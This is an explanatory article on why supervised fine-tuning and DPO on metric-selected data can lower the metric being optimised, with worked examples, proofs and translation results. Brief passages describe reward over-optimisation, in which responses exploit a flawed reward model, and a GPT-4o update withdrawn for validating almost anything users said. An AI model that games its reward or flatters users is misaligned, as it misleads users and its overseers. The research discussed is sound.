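# Why direct preference optimisation and fine-tuning on metric-preferred data can lower the metric they optimise

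## What does it mean to train a model toward a metric?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training. SFT trains the model to give higher probability to a fixed set of example responses. DPO trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better than the other. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers often choose the better responses with an automatic metric, a function that gives each response a number. They score a batch of candidates, train on the highest-scoring ones (or on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring ones), and expect the trained model's responses to score higher than before. They often do, but sometimes the model's average score on that same metric falls, even though the training loss decreased as it should.

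### Policies and metrics

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, called a policy. Each response is sampled from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different text. Training shifts probability between responses, and because the total is always one, making some responses more likely makes others less likely.

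A metric $m(x, y)$ can be almost anything that returns a number. A learned reward model, such as Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Its developers train it on human comparisons to give higher scores to the responses people preferred. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese group LLM-jp, uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as a judge, with instructions to write a short justification and then give a rating from 1 to 10 based on criteria such as usefulness, accuracy and depth.

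Text-overlap formulas are much simpler. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in a response also occur in a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > L \\ \exp(1 - L/c) & \text{if } c \le L \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that match the reference, $w_n$ is a weight, $c$ is the length of the response and $L$ is the length of the reference. The factor $BP$ penalises responses that are too short. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that asked for the world's population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. One response, like the reference, had a heading for each language and gave the figure 6.1 billion. It scored 0.18, and the other response scored 0.10.

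None of these metrics is the same as quality, meaning what the developers or users want. Chang and colleagues tested metrics on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already compared. BLEU, using five reference texts written by other models, gave the higher score to the answer users preferred in 74.2 per cent of pairs. Two learned reward models did slightly better, at around 76 to 78 per cent, and always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1 per cent of the time. So even a good metric ranks roughly a quarter of such pairs differently from users.

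### From scores to training data

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" A developer samples four responses from the model, and an LLM judge scores them. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity these four are the only responses the model can write.

| Response | Judge's score | Probability under the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." | 9 | 0.10 |
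| B: "About six minutes." | 7 | 0.30 |
| C: "It depends how you like it." | 4 | 0.40 |
| D: "Fifteen minutes." | 2 | 0.20 |

Weighting each score by its probability gives the starting model's average on this prompt: 0.9 + 2.1 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 5.0.

For SFT, the developer keeps A, discards the rest, and fine-tunes the model on the prompt followed by A. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this procedure under its usual name, rejection sampling. The selection step alone, sampling $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score, is called best-of-n. A developer can also use best-of-n without training, by showing users only the highest-scoring response. *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that this does not change the model's weights. Best-of-n then only searches through what the model already writes, and *Reinforcement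 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when the reward model is flawed, a larger $n$ makes it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

For DPO, the developer needs a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt, labelled chosen and rejected. The obvious rule is to take the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest as rejected, here A and D. LLM-jp applied this rule to four samples per prompt. For ordinary prompts, the best response had to score above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, so A and D would have passed on score. The developers also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 155,000 pairs remained for the smaller of LLM-jp's two models. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that strong contrast between the two responses was critical for its DPO gains.

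Candidate responses are on-policy if they are sampled from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from any other source. LLM-jp's DPO pairs were on-policy when training began, since its SFT model generated them. They did not stay fully on-policy, because training updated the model but not the pairs. Its SFT data was mostly off-policy from the start, because gpt-oss-120b generated most of the responses. gpt-oss-120b then graded those responses, and only the ones with full marks on all five of its grading scales were kept.

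### The two losses

Training means adjusting the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to lower a number called the loss. For SFT on $N$ selected responses $y_i^+$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i).$$

The loss falls when the selected responses become more probable. With A as the only training response, the loss starts at $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$ and falls to 1.90 if A's probability rises to 0.15.

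DPO takes more explaining, because it began as a shortcut for reinforcement learning. In that older approach the model writes responses, a reward function $r$ scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

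The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are identical. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started, even when moving further would increase the reward.

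Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant for the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one response beats another is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference in rewards matters there, so $Z(x)$, which is the same for both responses, cancels. What remains is a loss with no separate reward function in it:

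$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)\big].$$

The chosen response is $y^+$ and the rejected one is $y^-$, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are their implicit rewards. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. At the first step the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the chosen response's implicit reward and the rejected one's. The update is strongest on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly, and it weakens as the gap grows.

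The constant $\beta$ remains in the DPO loss, and a lower value permits much larger departures from the reference model. LLM-jp used 0.5, and many earlier experiments used 0.1. To open a gap of 2 between the implicit rewards at $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one must grow by a factor of $e^4$, about 55. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{20}$, nearly half a billion. However, the loss contains probability ratios only for the two responses in each pair, and never computes the KL divergence over the model's own responses.

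### The metric's value is in neither loss

The metric decides which responses enter the training data and how they are labelled, but its scores don't appear in these formulas. If the judge had given response A a 7.5 instead of a 9, A would still have been the best of the four responses and D the worst, so the training data, the losses and the trained model would have been the same. With thresholds like LLM-jp's, the scores have slightly more influence, but still only by determining which examples are kept or dropped.

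Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT and DPO on a fixed dataset, can correct a model that drifts toward low-scoring text. When Chang and colleagues trained models with BLEU as the reward, the models wrote new responses throughout training, and each response's BLEU score set the size and direction of the update. Low scores would therefore discourage the model from writing similar text.

In the egg example, suppose some SFT on A leaves the probabilities of A, B, C and D at 0.15, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.35. The loss has improved from 2.30 to 1.90, but the average score has dropped from 5.0 to 4.35 because most of the probability B lost went to D. (If SFT continued until A had all the probability, the average on this prompt would be 9, but that doesn't determine the average on other prompts.) Or suppose DPO on A against D, with $\beta = 0.5$, leaves the probabilities at 0.05, 0.13, 0.80 and 0.02. A has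 lost half of its probability and D nine tenths, so the gap between their implicit rewards has grown from 0 to 0.80 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.370. The average score has still dropped, to 4.6, because the vague response C now has most of the probability. Real training may or may not move probability in these ways, but neither loss rules it out.

The DPO case is also an example of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls along with the preference loss. The probability of C could grow unchecked because the pair did not include C. The coverage of the training pairs is the extent to which they include the responses the trained model may produce. Kim, Bai and colleagues observe in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that the DPO loss evaluates the policy only on responses in the data, so a policy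 can minimise the loss and behave arbitrarily on other responses.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Most of the numbers a developer tracks during a training run can improve while the model gets worse at what it is being trained to do.

The training loss is the quantity the optimiser lowers. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a lower DPO or SFT loss need not mean a higher win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a competitor's. They suggest choosing among saved versions of a DPO model by win rate instead of loss. There are practical cases too. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run that converged and still left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it had been before. (No metric had labelled those pairs. Each set a large model's response against a much smaller model's,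 and the benchmarks were a separate test.)

Training software also reports the margin and accuracy of the implicit reward. The margin is the gap between the chosen and the rejected response's implicit rewards, 0.80 in the egg example, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the gap is positive. Both describe how the model's probabilities have changed on existing responses, and neither measures the quality of new ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on human-labelled summaries and had GPT-4 judge the results. They found no discernible relationship between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate within any one model size. Some of the mismatch could come from disagreement between GPT-4 and the people who labelled the data.

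That explanation is harder to apply to a more recent result from *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), which used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with correctness again as the test. Its margin is slightly different, the plain difference in log-probability without the reference model. With randomly chosen pairs, that margin kept growing throughout training, but the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt stopped improving about halfway through.

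A related quantity, ranking accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It can differ from implicit-reward accuracy because the reference model may have started with the wrong order, as the egg model did with A at 0.10 and D at 0.20. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through a DPO run. Both rose at first, but later, when the model's weights were further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Humans had labelled the training data and GPT-4 judged the win rate, so here too the evaluator differed from the source of the training preferences.

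The training responses score high on the metric because it was used to select them. The egg model's SFT data scores 9 out of 10, and LLM-jp's SFT data has perfect marks from its judge. These scores are fixed before training starts, so they do not measure the trained model.

The held-out score is the metric's average on responses the model itself writes to prompts it was not trained on:

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new prompts}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[m(x,y)].$$

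This is the only one of the four that the procedure is meant to raise. It is surprisingly hard to find in the literature because many studies evaluate with a different judge from the one that chose the data. LLM-jp, for example, used gpt-oss-120b to pick the pairs and GPT-5.4 to grade the finished models' conversations. Using a different judge is a sensible precaution when testing whether the model is any good, but it does not show whether gpt-oss-120b would have scored the new model higher than the old one.

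### Three outcomes

Ideally, the held-out score and quality rise together. A translation experiment in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues, 2024) comes close to showing this. The researchers used the learned metric xCOMET-QE to choose the best of three candidate translations and fine-tuned a model on the winners. On new sentences translated into English, xCOMET-QE rose from 87.80 to 89.13. A second learned metric and chrF, which measures text overlap, also rose. These two metrics only approximate quality, but they played no part in choosing the data.

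Another possibility is over-optimisation, in which a model is optimised so far toward a proxy metric that the quality the proxy stands for falls, even if the proxy's own score still rises. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* recounts the textbook demonstration, a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of human preferences, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised policies against the small ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. Lambert separates this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model improves on the proxy for new prompts as well as old. In a more recent example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days in April 2025 because the model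 was validating almost anything users told it, although the update had looked good on the company's offline tests.

The remaining outcome is that the metric itself falls. In the same translation study, training with a relative of DPO on pairs labelled by chrF lowered the model's chrF score on translations into English from 58.53 to 45.32. Over-optimisation in the sense above cannot explain this, because a model that had learned to exploit chrF at the expense of good translation would have scored higher on it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also use "over-optimisation" for declines in win rate after DPO, where there is no separate proxy score that could keep rising. A held-out score can fall even when the metric measures quality perfectly, because the problem is in how training on the data the metric selected changes the responses the model writes.

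## When should the score rise?

Under ideal conditions, neither SFT on high-scoring responses nor DPO can lower the average score. The proofs rely on assumptions that real training meets only roughly. When a score falls, at least one of those assumptions has failed.

### SFT with a perfect fit

SFT trains a model to copy the distribution its examples come from. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) shows that minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence between that distribution and the model's. With unlimited examples and a model that can reach the minimum, the divergence is zero and the trained model writes exactly as the source does.

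Suppose the developer samples responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$ and gives each one a weight $w(x,y) \ge 0$. A threshold on the score gives weights of 0 or 1, and other selection rules give weights in between. A perfect fit then produces

$$\pi_1(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, w(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove this for the case in which the weight is the reward itself. The new average score on the prompt is $\mathbb{E}[wm]/\mathbb{E}[w]$, with both averages taken over the old policy. Subtracting the old average gives

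$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[m] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[m] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wm] - \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[m]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, m)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The covariance between weight and score cannot be negative if the weight never decreases as the score increases. If we draw two responses independently and multiply the difference in their weights by the difference in their scores, the product is never negative, because the higher-scoring response has at least as large a weight. The average of this product is twice the covariance.

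When the weight is the score itself, the gain is $\text{Var}(m)/\mathbb{E}[m]$, as *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022) proves, so it depends on how much the scores vary. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. A policy that picks each equally often succeeds half the time, and imitating its successes raises that only to 50.005 per cent. Russo also proves that the relative improvement at each decision equals the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved there. If SFT fits a model's own successes exactly, the gain can therefore be small only when the model barely changes. If a run changes the model a great deal and the score drops, the fit was not exact.

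An exact fit is a strong assumption, though. If a fixed test marks each response as pass or fail and the developer trains only on passes, a perfectly fitted model would always pass on any prompt where it had passed even once before training, but real fine-tuning falls well short of that.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give three responses to a prompt, with scores of 60, 70 and 90. The developer repeatedly samples two, keeps the higher-scoring one, and trains the model on the responses kept.

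| Score | Starting probability | Probability after best-of-2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 |

The 60-point response is kept only if both samples are that response, which has probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The 90-point response is kept if at least one sample is that response, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The 70-point response has the remaining 0.39. The average score rises from 69 to 74.7. Because the average weight is 1, this gain of 5.7 equals the covariance between weight and score. Best-of-4 would raise the average to 81.2.

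Selection cannot raise the average above 90, because the model never writes anything that scores higher. Training in rounds, with fresh samples each time, has the same limit. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated exact updates never lower the average and converge to the best result available from actions the starting policy already takes. If each sample is weighted by its score, the average in this example would be 70.9 after one round and 86.8 after ten.

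The guarantee applies only to the metric used for selection. Suppose a second judge gives the same three responses 80, 60 and 70. The best-of-2 policy then averages 68.6 on that judge's scores, compared with 72 for the original policy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a precise condition for models retrained on curated samples of their own output. The expected value of a reward rises if that reward has a non-negative covariance with the one used for selection. A fall in a different judge's scores therefore doesn't contradict the formula. Extra filters, such as a limit on length, also change the weights, so the covariance with the original metric could become negative.

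### The policy DPO aims for

For DPO, take two responses $y$ and $y'$ to one prompt, and let $d$ be the gap between their implicit rewards. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so that $y$ is the chosen response with probability $p = \sigma(m(y) - m(y'))$. The expected loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d),$$

and its derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = p$, which means that $d = m(y) - m(y')$. So at the minimum, the implicit-reward gap equals the score gap on every pair. If the pairs connect all the responses, directly or through a chain of comparisons, each implicit reward must equal the score plus a constant for the prompt. Writing out the implicit reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and solving for the policy gives

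$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(m(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

This is the same solution from which the derivation of DPO began, as Kim and colleagues note.

The average score under this policy rises as $\beta$ falls. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, differentiating the average gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[m] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[m^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[m]\big)^2 = \text{Var}_{\pi^*}(m) \ge 0.$$

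As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response.

The label probabilities set the units of $m$. Suppose ten points on the judge's scale count as one unit, so that the 60-point response loses to the 70-point one 73 per cent of the time and to the 90-point one 95 per cent of the time. The ideal policies are then as follows.

| $\beta$ | Probability of 60 | Probability of 70 | Probability of 90 | Average score |
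|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 0.406 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 71.9 |
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.262 | 0.474 | 76.8 |
| 1 | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.753 | 84.1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the two-unit gap between the 90-point and 70-point responses again requires the odds to grow by a factor of nearly half a billion. A real run will probably stop long before that, so at low $\beta$ the ideal solution is a poor guide to the model that training produces.

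Repeatedly retraining a model on selected samples can also lead to the ideal policy above. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a user who picks one of $K$ generated samples, with probability proportional to $e^r$ for a sample with reward $r$. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of retraining on the picks give this policy with $\beta = 1/t$, so each extra round has the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

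In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO and reinforcement learning are not equivalent in general, because the derivation of DPO assumes that the optimal policy gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. This assumption fails when the reference model leans strongly the other way, as in the row for $\beta = 5$, where the 60-point response is still more likely than the 90-point one. But the algebra above doesn't use that assumption, and the average still rises in that row. Their objection matters to anyone who expects the trained model to rank responses correctly, since the loss rewards only improvement relative to the reference.

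### What the proofs assume

| Assumption | Method | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model wrote the candidates | SFT | With off-policy examples, the formula gives the gain over whatever wrote them, which may score lower than the model did. |
| There is enough data | Both | The derivations use exact averages over responses and labels. |
| The model can represent the solution | Both | A model with limited capacity may be unable to raise one response without raising others. |
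| The optimiser reaches the solution | Both | The proofs describe the minimum of the loss and not the models along the way. |
| Prompts and decoding are the same at test time | Both | The averages are over the training prompts and over ordinary sampling from the policy. |
| Labels follow Bradley–Terry probabilities | DPO | If the higher score always wins, no finite gap minimises the loss. |
| The pairs have full coverage | DPO | The loss does not determine the probabilities of responses missing from the pairs. |

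DPO has the same ideal solution whether or not the responses are on-policy, provided that the pairs cover every response the model might generate. No dataset of real text does, which is one reason the source of the pairs matters in practice.

The data requirement is also hard to meet, even with a large dataset. Developers often keep only one response or one pair per prompt, which gives little information about the ideal distribution for that prompt, so the model has to generalise from other prompts. It has to generalise again, to new prompts, when the developer measures the held-out score.

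Zeng and colleagues note that an optimiser cannot minimise the SFT loss exactly for non-convex models such as neural networks. They know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance.

Even if training is perfect, the measured score can fall because of how responses are decoded. Suppose a model has a 51 per cent chance of giving a response that begins with "Yes" and scores 70. Its other two responses begin with "No": one scores 60 and has probability 0.29, and the other scores 100 and has probability 0.20. Training gives the 100-point response a weight of 1.4 and the others a weight of 1, which raises the average score from 73.1 to 75.1. But the developer tests the model with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Before training, greedy decoding chose "Yes" and scored 70. After training, "No" is the more probable opening, at 53 per cent, and the 60-point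 response is still slightly more likely than the 100-point one, so greedy decoding scores 60.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and two-stage reinforcement learning reach the same solutions if optimisation is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, and the policy can represent the best solutions. An experiment in the paper gives some idea of how far practice departs from this ideal. It compares DPO on a fixed set of human preference pairs with DPO on pairs sampled from the model itself and labelled by a reward model trained on the same human preferences. Both runs began from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model and used the same loss, hyperparameters and number of steps. The win rate against human-written summaries was 49.7 per cent with the fixed pairs and 56.1 per cent with the model's own pairs. GPT-4o judged the summaries, so these win rates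 are not held-out scores from the reward model that labelled the pairs.

### Win-rate correspondence and consistency

The proofs above concern the end of training. Zhang and Ranganath's result concerns the steps before that, when a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate, and their framework covers both. The result is also relevant to average scores, because under Bradley–Terry preferences the average reward is a transformed kind of win rate.

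They define two properties of a training objective. It has win-rate correspondence if any improvement in the objective also improves the win rate. It has win-rate consistency if the model that scores best on the objective also has the highest achievable win rate. Directly maximising the win rate has both properties by definition. A KL penalty trades win rate against divergence from the reference model, so the definitions change. Correspondence then means that improving the objective either raises the win rate or reduces the divergence, and consistency means that the model that scores best on the objective has the highest win rate among models that diverge no more than it does.

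DPO has consistency in this weaker sense, because its ideal solution is the one derived above, but it lacks correspondence. One cause is that the dataset stays fixed while the model's responses change. Sampling new pairs throughout training would not completely fix this. Zhang and Ranganath construct a case with three responses, A, B and C, in which A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. They compare two possible trained models, computing the loss with pairs sampled from each model and from the starting model.

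| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.43, 0.01 |
| DPO loss | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate over the starting model | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first model has the better loss, but it wins slightly less often and has moved slightly further from the starting model. These differences are enough to disprove even the weaker form of correspondence.

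SFT on preferred responses lacks both properties. Its loss measures how well the model imitates the selected text, so a partial improvement can come with a lower win rate. Its ideal solution also stops short of the best policy. If the starting model writes both responses in each pair, perfect SFT on the winners has a win rate over that model of

$$0.5 + 2\,\text{Var}(\text{average probability of winning}),$$

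where the variance is over the starting model's responses, averaged over prompts. This is the covariance formula again, with each response weighted by its average chance of winning. In the example with scores of 60, 70 and 90, those chances are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.90 if ties count as half a win. The variance is 0.07, so the model trained on best-of-2 winners beats the original 64 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the 90-point response would win 90 per cent of the time.

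By this analysis, reinforcement learning should do best, followed by DPO and then SFT. Zhang and Ranganath tested the prediction on Pythia-2.8b, a small model from 2023, with two preference datasets. The same judge model relabelled the training pairs and measured the final win rates. SFT performed about as well as the formula predicted, as did DPO at higher values of $\beta$, but reinforcement learning fell well short.

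The win rate was below 50 per cent in 19 of the 72 reinforcement-learning configurations, so the judge preferred the starting model, although a few of these results were within the margin of error. The lowest win rate was 33.8 per cent. Imperfect reward models do not explain the shortfall, since giving the algorithm direct access to the judge did not reliably help. The win rate was better predicted by how well a run had optimised its own objective than by the choice of objective, the value of $\beta$ or the accuracy of the preference model. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that optimisation was the main obstacle. Their evidence for this is a correlation across runs of one small model, with 100 test prompts for each dataset. The results still show that training on an objective with both properties can lower a model's score from the judge it was trained to satisfy.

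## Where has the score been seen to fall?

The translation experiments of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide the best-documented falls in score after SFT and preference training. Their models are old, but the design suits the question well because the researchers selected training data with three different metrics, tested every model on all three, and ran both SFT and a method related to DPO on the same data. Most of the runs raised the score, which makes it easier to see what was different about the ones that lowered it.

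### The translation experiments

The researchers started from ALMA-13B, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. Their data contained over 20,000 sentence pairs and covered translation between English and five other languages (Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese). Each sentence had three candidate translations: one from ALMA-13B, one from GPT-4, and a human-written reference. A metric scored the candidates. The highest-scoring one became the chosen translation, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected translation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only the chosen translations.

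Two of the metrics, xCOMET-QE and CometKiwi, are learned models that score a translation against the original sentence without using a reference translation. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

The preference method was contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta u)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta), \qquad u = \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x).$$

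The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model (unrelated to the reference translation). It compares the current probabilities of the two translations, regardless of their starting values. The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen translations. Training ran for one pass over the data with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

They tested the models on 17,471 sentences from WMT'22, the 2022 test set of an annual machine translation competition. They used greedy decoding, so each score is based on one translation per sentence, not an average over samples. For every row below, they used the same metric to choose the training data and to score the trained model.

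| Metric | Direction | Starting model | After SFT | After CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-QE | Into English | 87.80 | 89.13 | 89.95 |
| xCOMET-QE | Out of English | 91.91 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| CometKiwi | Into English | 80.86 | 81.70 | 82.04 |
| CometKiwi | Out of English | 81.17 | 81.93 | 83.64 |
| chrF | Into English | 58.53 | 56.97 | 45.32 |
| chrF | Out of English | 49.49 | 50.30 | 42.50 |

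With either learned metric, SFT and CPO both raised the score into and out of English, and CPO raised it more. With chrF, SFT lowered the score by about 1.5 points into English and raised it a little out of English. CPO lowered it by 13 points into English and 7 out of English, and chrF fell in all ten language directions, even though the CPO loss contains a term that directly rewards making the chosen translations more likely.

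The translations into English also got worse by other measures, with BLEU dropping from 31.78 to 19.41 and xCOMET-QE from 87.80 to 78.51. A few language directions did not follow this pattern. From English into German, chrF fell by 6 points while xCOMET-QE rose slightly, from 96.32 to 96.87.

### When one source always wins

chrF compares a translation with the reference, so the reference itself always scores 100. In the chrF data the human translation was therefore the chosen one every time. The metric's only real decision was whether to reject ALMA's translation or GPT-4's.

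When the researchers removed the references from the pool and used chrF to choose between the ALMA and GPT-4 translations, CPO raised chrF instead of lowering it. The score rose from 58.53 to 60.63 into English and from 49.49 to 51.11 out of English, the highest chrF of any model in the study. SFT on the same data reached 60.17 and 50.57.

They also ran the opposite test, in which they used xCOMET-QE for the labels but built three datasets that each took all their chosen translations from a single source. They dropped any sentence for which that source's translation did not outscore at least one other candidate, so the chosen translation had the higher xCOMET-QE score in every remaining pair.

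| Source of every chosen translation | Into English, SFT | Into English, CPO | Out of English, SFT | Out of English, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting model) | 87.80 | 87.80 | 91.91 | 91.91 |
| ALMA-13B | 88.17 | 87.94 | 91.94 | 91.75 |
| Human references | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 |
| GPT-4 | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 |

When human references were the chosen translations, CPO lowered the model's xCOMET-QE score by nearly 6 points into English and 5 out of English. So the chrF result was not just an effect of how text-overlap metrics are calculated. GPT-4's translations had the highest average xCOMET-QE on the training sentences, at 94.58 against 93.09 for ALMA-13B and 91.84 for the references, but choosing them every time still lowered the score out of English.

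Human references did not lower the score in the ordinary xCOMET-QE data, where they could be either the chosen or the rejected translation in a pair. The chosen translations averaged 76 on chrF and the rejected ones 78, while machine translations averaged only about 60, so both groups must have contained many references. CPO raised xCOMET-QE on this data, and leaving the references out made little difference (89.91 into English and 92.44 out of English).

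The researchers used eleven datasets for both SFT and CPO, counting one built entirely from ALMA's own translations, and tested each model in two directions, which gave each method 22 scores on the metric that labelled the data. SFT lowered one of these scores and CPO lowered six. All seven falls were in the four datasets where a single source supplied every chosen translation, either because the researchers fixed that source or because chrF could only rank it first. In the other seven datasets, the chosen translation came from whichever source the metric scored highest, and all 14 CPO scores rose.

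The same split appears on the next year's test set, WMT'23, where CPO lowered five of the eight scores in the fixed-source datasets and none of the other 14. The smallest WMT'22 fall, with ALMA-13B as the chosen source, did not recur, so it was probably noise. These results still come from one starting model and one set of training sentences, and the researchers did not set out to test the split between fixed and free choice across all their data. But the split fits their results better than the simpler explanation that human references are bad training data, because SFT on those references raised xCOMET-QE.

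### Pairs from the model's own translations

To build a dataset without outside translations, the researchers sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA-13B and ranked them with xCOMET-QE. They used one that scored above the model's usual greedy translation as the chosen translation and one that scored below it as the rejected translation. The average scores matched those of the three-source data, at about 97.3 for chosen translations and 87.8 for rejected ones.

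CPO on these pairs raised xCOMET-QE to 89.35 into English and 92.69 out of English, and SFT raised it to 88.51 and 92.17. These gains were slightly smaller than with three sources, so the outside translations seem to have added something their scores do not measure. But the model's own translations affected the other metrics less. After CPO, chrF out of English was 49.02, close to the original 49.49, while the three-source pairs had lowered it to 47.69.

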